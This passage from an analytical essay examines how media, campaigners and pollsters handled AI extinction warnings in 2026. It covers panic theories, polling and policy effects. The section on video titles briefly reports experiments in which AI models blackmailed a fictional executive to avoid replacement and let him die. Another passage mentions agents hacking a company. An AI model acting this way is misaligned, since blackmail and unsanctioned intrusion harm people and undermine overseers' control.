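Bareis finds that the New York Times used the language of battle more than the chief executives did. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the newspaper that the words "race" and "being first" sometimes concerned him. But an executive has reason to dislike a word that makes his company sound careless. The metaphor may have been accurate as well as exciting, since Coxon, who had worked at two of the competing companies, also described them as racing.

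The study is one researcher's interpretation of selected articles, so it can show how the story developed but not how typical those articles were. Bareis's harshest claim, that people who promote hype don't care whether what they say is true, is hard to apply to everyone on the list of 17. The list includes Hinton, who gave up his job at Google to speak freely.

### Panic as a diagnosis

Critics of this coverage often call it a panic, a word with a history in sociology. In a 1972 study, Stanley Cohen used the term "moral panic" for the British reaction to fights at seaside resorts between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers. In a moral panic, a small incident gets sensational coverage, public figures condemn those involved as a threat to society's values, experts offer remedies, and the authorities bring in controls that often outlast the scare. Under his theory, fear should far exceed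 the harm and settle on an unpopular group, which Cohen called "folk devils".

In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, published by the Abundance Institute, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) define "technopanic" as "intense public, political, and academic responses" to new media or technologies. They expect news outlets to compete for the most outlandish headline and frightened lawmakers to pass rules that block useful inventions. They call Kevin Roose's New York Times story about the Bing chatbot a turning point. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that a company would normally just fix such a bug and apologise, but that the story about this one had become one of the most-read in the newspaper's history.

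Weiss-Blatt and colleagues think campaigners and companies both profit from the panic. Campaigners ask for money to prevent the catastrophe, and companies boast that their product is powerful enough to need controlling. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also list signs of a technopanic, such as talk of the end times, references to *The Terminator*, demands for sweeping regulation and silence about trade-offs.

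On the left, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, describe the AI scare as an inverted moral panic. In Cohen's model, respectable outsiders condemn a weak group, whereas Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the heads and investors of the leading AI companies spread this fear themselves, and that its object is an imaginary superhuman machine. They add that because "AI" covers so many technologies, people who protest against it in general help make it look like a single powerful being. They think the scare draws attention away from pollution, lost jobs and the companies' responsibility for their own products. For example, describing the Hugging Face hack as the work of "rogue" agents made OpenAI's security failure look like a software quirk.

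The two accounts agree that companies use fear as marketing, but disagree about who the resulting rules would hurt. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues worry about innovation in general, whereas Luccioni and LaCroix think costly rules could protect the biggest companies from smaller ones. The inverted version also exaggerates the industry's role, since Huang and Andreessen have spent years attacking the warnings, and Yudkowsky and Hinton have given them without running an AI company.

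Neither theory can show that people are too afraid. A moral panic is by definition out of proportion, so anyone who uses the term must first establish how large the danger is. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues use a definition of technopanic that also covers an intense response to a real danger. Their warning signs can't distinguish exaggerated fear from justified fear either. In 1955 Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell and other scientists warned that nuclear weapons might end the human race and asked governments to renounce war. They used apocalyptic language and made a sweeping demand, but few people now consider the fear of nuclear war a technopanic. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues say that calling a reaction a technopanic doesn't mean the technology is harmless.

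### The complaints about September 2026

Many critics of the coverage that followed Coxon's resignation complained that reporters passed on probabilities without asking where they came from. Ioan Marc Jones (2026) wrote in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug, that journalists "parrot the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence".

A number needs a source more than a vague statement does, because it sounds like the result of a calculation. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of two people who predict an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Nobody would take that figure seriously without seeing their evidence. The article says that estimates of extinction risk don't come from any validated model or method either. It doesn't accuse the forecasters of trying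 to mislead people, or treat all numerical forecasting as useless.

Hubinger presented his figure as an opinion by writing "I personally think". A reporter who drops those words turns it into something like a measurement. Critics make similar mistakes. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the data journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) rightly pointed out that data didn't support the 10% figure, but also described it as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. That attaches Coxon's deadline to Hubinger's estimate, which covered a whole decade.

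Some outlets explained the figures. The day after Coxon's post, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) told readers there was "no scientific way" to determine the odds, and that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction while others include lesser disasters. Forlini wrote in Fortune (2026) that Coxon had offered no proof and no specific examples for regulators to act on, and was more likely to cause anxiety than change.

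Another complaint is that the coverage gave sceptics only a token place. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, the technology journalist Karl Bode (2026) saw only "performative wrangling" with the issues and thought the coverage almost ignored corruption and deregulation. But he also misdescribed the warning, writing that Coxon expected software to gain human-level awareness. Coxon's post was about superintelligence, which concerns ability rather than awareness.

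Sceptics also received coverage. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) complained that hardly a news site or cable show had resisted the doom story, but it gave most of its space to the opposite case. It quoted Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, who said that predictions of extinction are "better understood as prophecies" because they rest on assumptions nobody can test. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues acknowledged that extinction threats from AI "cannot be ruled out", but thought they probably should be.

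How much space news articles should give sceptics depends on how many informed people agree with them. In Field's survey of AI experts, 43% thought that catastrophic risks were generally overstated. If that figure is roughly right, one sceptical sentence at the end of an article is too little. But the survey was small, and most respondents also thought researchers should be concerned about such risks.

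Nobody seems to have counted how often the September coverage failed in these ways. The critics chose their own examples, as did anyone defending the press. Researchers could settle much of the argument by checking whether a random sample of articles that repeated a probability explained whose estimate it was, what event it covered, by what date, and how the person reached it.

Critics on the left and right complained about how the press treated Coxon. The Daily Wire objected that the Wall Street Journal's article did not mention how new he was to Anthropic until the tenth paragraph. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) objected that the New York Times had presented him as a brave rebel. Both thought somebody was using him, but the right suspected campaigners who want more regulation, while Bode suspected the technology industry.

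### Paying for an audience

Campaigners can reach the public without news coverage by paying creators who already have an audience. ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns on AI safety, sponsored an episode of the popular science series SciShow that got 1.8 million views. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many as the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel, which got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, has a fund for creators who make online content about AI.

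ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, told the newspaper that there was a "massive awareness gap" and that people, including himself, now get much of their information from new media. The figures support his point about reach, but they don't show that viewers believed or remembered the message. Some people who click on a science video will skip the sponsor segment.

A sponsor also benefits from the creator's reputation. Viewers who trust a presenter on volcanoes may also trust them on AI, which the presenter may understand no better than they do. A paid message can still be true, and a creator can take money to say something they already believe, but viewers need to know about the payment to judge the message and the presenter for themselves. Regulators wrote most disclosure rules for products, and it is less clear how far those rules cover messages about policy.

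Online videos also get more views when their titles use the most frightening word that still sounds accurate. One of ControlAI's collaborations had the title "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Another video about AI quickly became popular after "murder" replaced "blackmail" in its title. Both words have some basis in research. In experiments that Anthropic published in June 2025, AI models in a fictional company threatened to expose an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. In a more contrived version, many of them cancelled an emergency alert and left him to die. But the executive was fictional too, and someone who saw only the word "murder" could easily think that an AI had killed a real person.

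A creator who tries two honest titles for each video and keeps the more popular one will, over many videos, drift towards scarier wording without anyone having to lie. Newspapers face the same temptation with headlines, but a creator can see within hours which wording attracts more viewers and change the title.

### Money on every side

David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in 2025, has called the donors and organisations behind AI warnings the "Doomer Industrial Complex". The phrase recalls President Eisenhower's "military-industrial complex", and suggests that a few rich people have manufactured the public's fear.

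Sacks is right that much of the money comes from a few donors. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues report that Elon Musk was the Future of Life Institute's main funder until 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it $665.8 million in a joke cryptocurrency. The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, got most of its 2022 funding from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Gary Marcus, who does not want to speed up AI, thinks "doomers" have raised perhaps a billion dollars or more, according to Science and Culture Today's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026). He does not break down that total, and grants for laboratory research spread much less fear than grants for advertising.

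Critics applied the same argument to Coxon. The conservative site Townhall reported in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) that he had received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz's foundations. The scholarship is a weak motive for a man who left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested. Donors who worry about AI also look for people who share that worry, so grants and opinions would be linked even if the money changed no one's mind. Townhall conceded that none of this necessarily disproved Coxon's claims. It also noted that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, so a slowdown could cost him money.

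People who want fewer restrictions on AI also have large sums to spend. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a new super PAC that started with more than $100 million in commitments. A super PAC is an American political group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. AI companies also buy commercials and pay online creators to recommend their products. This marketing isn't usually called an industrial complex, although it puts far more positive messages about AI in front of the public than ControlAI could afford to answer.

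The AI industry and campaigners sometimes overlap. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, and advertised its chatbot during the Super Bowl.

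## Do warnings change what the public fears and ranks as important?

Campaigners who sponsor videos and executives who publish essays about AI risk both expect to change minds. Some critics agree that the warnings work but object to the result. They think that people who hear about extinction worry less about the harms AI already causes, such as misinformation, biased decisions and lost privacy, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis.

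### The argument for distraction

Six days after Coxon's post, Lennard (2026) restated the hypothesis in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. She declined to guess whether Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk believed their own warnings. Either way, she wrote, such talk is "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" of AI, and it came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

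A distraction can be convenient for a company and still not work. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out what the argument assumes. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. Technology executives dominate debates on policy while arguing that they should regulate themselves.
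3. AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. Politicians write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT excited investors and alarmed researchers at the same time. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, usually by playing dangers down, as tobacco companies did. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes (realistic faked images, audio or video) but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also argue that attention isn't a fixed quantity, since rules against present harms may reduce future ones too. They concede that there are some trade-offs,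 and that cleaning bias out of training data, for example, might do little to prevent an AI takeover.

One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for a campaigning group, the Future of Life Institute, so he has an interest in the answer. The seven show that attention to present harms held steady or grew while talk of extinction spread, but it might have grown faster without that talk. Finding out would require comparing people who heard the warnings with similar people who didn't.

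### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi made this comparison in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered the experiments by recording their hypotheses before collecting any data.

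Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short lead texts, one group only about AI's existential risks, another only about its immediate harms, and the third only about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be if they happened. Not every study included all three ratings.

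If the distraction hypothesis were right, people who read about extinction would rate present harms lower than the control group did. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
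| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P-values because they tested 69 hypotheses. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about three or four of those tests would seem to show an effect even if the headlines had none.

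The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower ratings of its capacity to cause present harm, and in Study 1 they raised them. In Study 3, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

The exception is Study 2, in which people who had read about extinction thought that present harms would matter less if they happened. The adjusted P-value of 0.051 is too close to the threshold to dismiss the result. Study 3, which was larger, did not replicate it. Based on Study 3's unadjusted P-value of 0.45, the true effect in that study was probably between −0.18 and +0.40. That range excludes a fall as large as Study 2's but not a small one. Half of Study 2's participants were British, which might explain some of the difference, or Study 2's result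 may have been due to chance.

Even a real fall in how seriously people rate present harms would be hard to interpret, because someone who has just read about the end of humanity may rate a deepfake scandal as less significant by comparison and still want a law against deepfakes as much as before.

The experiments have other limits. Participants saw one set of headlines and answered immediately, whereas someone who followed the news in September 2026 saw the same warning dozens of times. They came from Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies, and Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples only for ideology and gender. All three experiments took place in 2024, before any AI agent had hacked a company on its own initiative. Because the control group read nothing, the experiments can't fully separate the effect of reading about extinction from that of reading about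 AI at all.

A more basic limit is that the experiments measured the public's concern, while many critics worry about the attention of lawmakers and funders. A survey participant can raise every rating at once, but a Senate committee has limited time for hearings, and a foundation can't give the same $10 million to both a laboratory studying superintelligence and a group investigating biased software. Warnings could therefore severely distract lawmakers and funders even if public concern stayed the same. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but they tested their hypothesis with the ratings.

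### Which warnings people find compelling

Some campaigners think extinction warnings have too little effect. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want the public to demand rules for AI, and argue that three years of prominent extinction warnings had not produced that demand. They suggest three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth builds up, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

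An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, and for each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. A message picked as most compelling about as often as least compelling would score around zero.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse, with existential risk last. The mental health average was low largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without it, the theme scored about zero.

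This method is good at separating messages that would all score high on an ordinary rating scale, but it measures only relative appeal. Someone unmoved by all four messages still has to pick one as the most compelling, so the jobs message could rank first without persuading anyone to sign a petition. In the team's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

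The paper's summary also overstates its results. It says that existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but the theme came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Less than a year later, Coxon's post about extinction reached a bigger audience than any of the earlier warnings. That counts against the idea that the public won't pay attention to the subject, though viewing a post is very different from contacting a representative.

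#### An evening at Harvard

One small study suggests that people can change their minds after hearing the extinction argument discussed for an hour. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience joined in. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of human power, rose from 50% to 70%. Respondents were told to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded.

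The 20-point rise in the median exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median could only jump from the middle of one range (40–60%) to the middle of the next (60–80%). The mean rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 gave the same answer, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

How far people moved depended on what they already knew:

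| Familiarity with the argument | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing about the subject before. Newcomers may have changed their views most because they heard a good argument for the first time, or because they had not yet heard the best replies to it. The ten experts had presumably heard both, but two people changing their minds is too little evidence for a conclusion. Field's survey fits the same pattern, since short texts barely changed the views of the AI experts it surveyed, most of whom already knew a lot about AI.

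The audience was unusually worried before Soares spoke. It already put the danger at 50%, while AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Soares also co-authored the study, which had no comparison group and did not survey the audience again a month later. People who have just listened to a speaker may give the answer they think the speaker wants, even anonymously. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if they tended to be people the talk hadn't convinced, the real change was smaller.

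### Believing without ranking

People can believe a warning without acting on it, and the issue's salience (how important they think it is compared with other issues) can stay low. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

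Only about 2% of voters both expected AI to end humanity and ranked it in their top two, while a quarter expected extinction but left AI out of their top two. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction ranked AI that high, compared with about 5 or 6% of everyone else. Rounding could shift these figures by a few points, but expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to where people ranked AI.

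Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger from AI stays theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives, and that opinion can then move fast. Jain compared this to abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, which protected abortion rights nationwide, would be unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans once it happened.

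Some people may also leave AI off their lists because they feel they can't do anything about it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry about AI is his job, brought up the killer robots of *The Terminator* in an interview for an Associated Press poll. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

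I suspect that many of the 27% also don't hold the belief firmly. They can say "likely" to a pollster without consequence and without committing to a date. It would be odd for someone who really expected everyone to die within ten years to worry more about grocery prices.

Like The Argument's voters, people in a five-country survey gave AI low priority. In June 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, although 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

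### The polls of September 2026

In the weeks after Coxon's post, several pollsters asked Americans about the danger. Their results sound alike in headlines, but the questions were different.

The most quoted figure, that 63% of Americans think AI could destroy humanity, comes from a Politico poll. The research firm Public First conducted it online with 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Without the "moderate" group, the share is 37%. In its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, Common Dreams described all three groups as afraid, although someone can consider a risk moderate without fearing it.

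Public First asked the same question in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Between 55% and 65% of respondents, depending on the country, saw at least a moderate risk, according to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results. On average 12% chose "almost certainly", and between 22% and 33% saw very little risk or none.

Quinnipiac University's figure is higher because its question was easier to say yes to. Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, reports that 73% of Americans were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". With both "could" and "potentially" in the question, a person who puts the chance of disaster at 1% might honestly answer "somewhat concerned".

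In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 73% also expressed a worry, but a different one: that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent "serious harm to society", according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Serious harm could mean mass unemployment or a wave of fraud, so the two identical percentages don't confirm each other.

YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS from 16 to 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using the models to do harm. This question doesn't mention extinction either.

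Placed in order of date, the questions that do mention humanity's survival seem to show fear soaring:

| Poll | When | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | March 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
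| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The apparent rise from 27% to 73% cannot be used to measure the effect of the warnings, because each figure comes from a different question. The Argument asked registered voters whether extinction was likely, which is a much stronger claim than that it is possible. Comparing different polls can also produce an apparent fall. In May, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and in October 64% told the Associated Press-NORC Center the same thing. That difference is not evidence that Coxon reduced public concern.

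The form of a question affects the answers as much as its wording does. When YouGov asked people in several Western countries to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list, 9–16% included robots or AI, while 53–65% included nuclear war. Someone who reported a moderate risk from AI in Politico's poll could still leave it out of their top three in YouGov's.

A single poll can show how common a worry is, but not whether it is spreading. Digi24's Romanian report *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* ("Panic about artificial intelligence is spreading globally") relies on Politico's six-country poll, for which Public First had surveyed each country only once.

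The September polls are a rough check on the distraction hypothesis outside the laboratory, and they suggest that talk of extinction did little to distract the public from present harms. After three weeks of talk about machines that kill everyone, 52% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. Common Dreams quotes an Associated Press poll, published eight days after Coxon's post, in which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025.

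### Did September move opinion?

To measure a change in opinion, a pollster has to ask the same kind of sample the same question before and after. Our World in Data notes that such long-running, comparable data on AI is rare, and that most surveys measure opinion only at a single point in time.

The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the pollster began asking in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. The margin for the change between the two polls is larger, because both could be off.

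If the August sample was the same size, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,277) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 3.8 points. The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of just under 1 point to a rise of nearly 7. If opinion had not moved at all, two polls of this size would still differ by 3 points or more about 12% of the time. Weighting, which pollsters use to make samples resemble the population, usually adds to the uncertainty.

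The 3-point rise may be real, but the two polls were too small to establish it. Ipsos would have needed about 2,000 people in each poll for a gap of that size to be just statistically significant, and about 4,000 for a good chance of detecting a real rise that large. The figures make a huge shift unlikely. In the September poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Even if the whole rise came from those people, only about one in 23 of them would have changed their answer.

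In September Quinnipiac also asked again whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. 53% of Americans thought it would, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed since March. But this question would miss much of what Coxon was warning about, because a person could start to fear that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 and still give the same answer about chatbots at work or school.

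The repeated question closest to his warning is about AI ending humanity, but the readings are three years apart. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals were concerned about this in 2023 and 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If the warning had persuaded everyone equally, concern would have risen in both groups. It may have risen only among liberals because people tend to follow their own side's politicians, and by 2026 a Republican president was calling the danger a hoax. Liberals may also have come to distrust AI companies for other reasons, and then found the warnings easier to believe.

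The party gap is smaller among the most worried. In Politico's poll, 17% of people on the right and 17% on the left said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, while 61% on the right and 72% on the left saw at least a moderate risk of it. The gap is wider on a more general question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

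Concern was also growing before September, so comparing September 2026 with any earlier year would attribute to the warnings a rise that had already happened. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, and over the same period the share who thought the people leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47% (Quinnipiac University, 2026). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported in August that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and that young adults' concern was rising.

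Other repeated questions show a similar climb:

- Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025.
- Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27% of workers worried technology could make their own jobs obsolete, up 7 points in a year. Gallup published this a week after Coxon's post, but normally does the survey in August.
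- In Australia, the share who thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits went from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026, according to Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026).

These increases are much larger than the 3 points in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, and most of them concern jobs and everyday risks. The difference suggests that a single dramatic month matters less than years of news and personal experience. Warnings may still have contributed, because Amodei and others had been warning about jobs since 2025. A better test would follow the same people over time and compare those who noticed the September warnings with those who did not.

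### What voters put first in the autumn

The September warnings may have made AI more important to the public, but they did not make it the top issue. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) reports that more Americans than ever named inflation as their most important issue in early October. Inflation had been the top issue for four years. In Gallup's pre-election survey, the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran came first (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026).

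A list of only the top-ranked issues can miss a big change further down. If the share of voters who put AI in their top two issues had doubled from the 6% The Argument found, AI would still have been far from the top. Repeating The Argument's question would show whether the share had doubled.

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,062 adults between 28 September and 4 October for *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026). Half were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. About as many were very concerned about people being unable to find work (48%), and far fewer about the stock market (21%). Many more were very concerned about energy prices (74%), food and consumer goods prices (73%), healthcare costs (69%) and housing costs (66%).

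Pew also recorded a surge in concern about energy prices. In January, 43% of Americans were very concerned about the price of petrol and energy. The share rose to 60% by July, after the United States had gone to war with Iran, and to 74% by October. People didn't need an expert to warn them, because they saw the price every time they filled the tank. Jain expects a similar surge in concern about AI if the harm becomes visible, but polls on AI have shown nothing close to it so far.

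Other surveys make AI look much more important. In Chapman University's annual survey of fears, Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of cyberterrorism, climate change or not having enough money for the future, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). This result and the polls in which the economy comes first can both be true, because people can fear many things at once, while a question about the most important issue makes them choose. They can fear what AI might do to the economy in future and still care more about current prices.

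In the Associated Press-NORC poll in October, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted the government to protect workers. But few thought either party was better at handling AI. Voters who care about AI but see no difference between the parties' handling of it have little reason to base their vote on the issue.

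## Do warnings change policy?

Officials can act on a warning even when few voters rank the subject highly, and what they do shows how much the warning achieved. The easiest response is a mention, in which a politician repeats the warning or calls it serious. A place on the agenda takes more effort, because an institution has to devote time and staff to the subject, for instance by holding a summit, opening an inquiry or drafting a bill. A binding rule is one that somebody can enforce against people who would rather ignore it. Voluntary agreements between a government and a company count here as places on the agenda, because nobody can directly enforce them.

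The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that governments tend to act when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political moment coincide. A warning can draw attention to the problem, but other people usually have to write the bill and win the election.

### The letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. No leading company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

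Two months later the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction. It proposed no measures, so politicians could endorse it without promising anything. Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning to the European Parliament that September. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite her speech as evidence that the idea of catastrophic AI is already creating "political lock-in effects". They also cite a Californian bill, SB 1047, and the appointment of Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who shares the fear, to chair a European working group on a code of practice. But the speech only mentioned the warning, the working group only gave the issue a place on the agenda, and the bill failed. These examples show some influence but are weak evidence of lock-in.

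Britain did most to put the danger on the international agenda. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced a summit on AI safety about a week after the extinction statement, and governments met at Bletchley Park in November. The Bletchley Declaration had 28 signatories and focused heavily on safety, according to MeriTalk. It acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but was not binding. The safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up around that time mattered more. Britain's, now the AI Security Institute, tested Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026, so an institute dating from the first round of warnings supplied evidence about a later one.

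President Biden's October 2023 executive order went further than the declaration. It required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, but it also relied heavily on voluntary commitments, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. Any president can cancel a predecessor's executive order, and Trump cancelled this one on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

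The letters' clearest legal effect in the United States is in state law. SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft, would have created an oversight board, required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, followed it a year later with SB 53, the disclosure law that Anthropic endorsed. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents, and Newsom signed it two and a half years after the pause letter. New York and Illinois have since copied it, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). The warnings therefore contributed to a binding rule, but it came later and was milder than the people who gave them had wanted.

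The letters' influence on the European Union's AI Act is harder to judge. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, long before the letters, but negotiators added duties for the most powerful general-purpose models in 2023, when the letters were in the news.

### How extinction left the agenda

By 2025 most governments had stopped talking about extinction. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Trump administration has renamed the American institute twice, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. David Sacks wanted to unwind federal safety work and, in Axios' summary, "let them cook".

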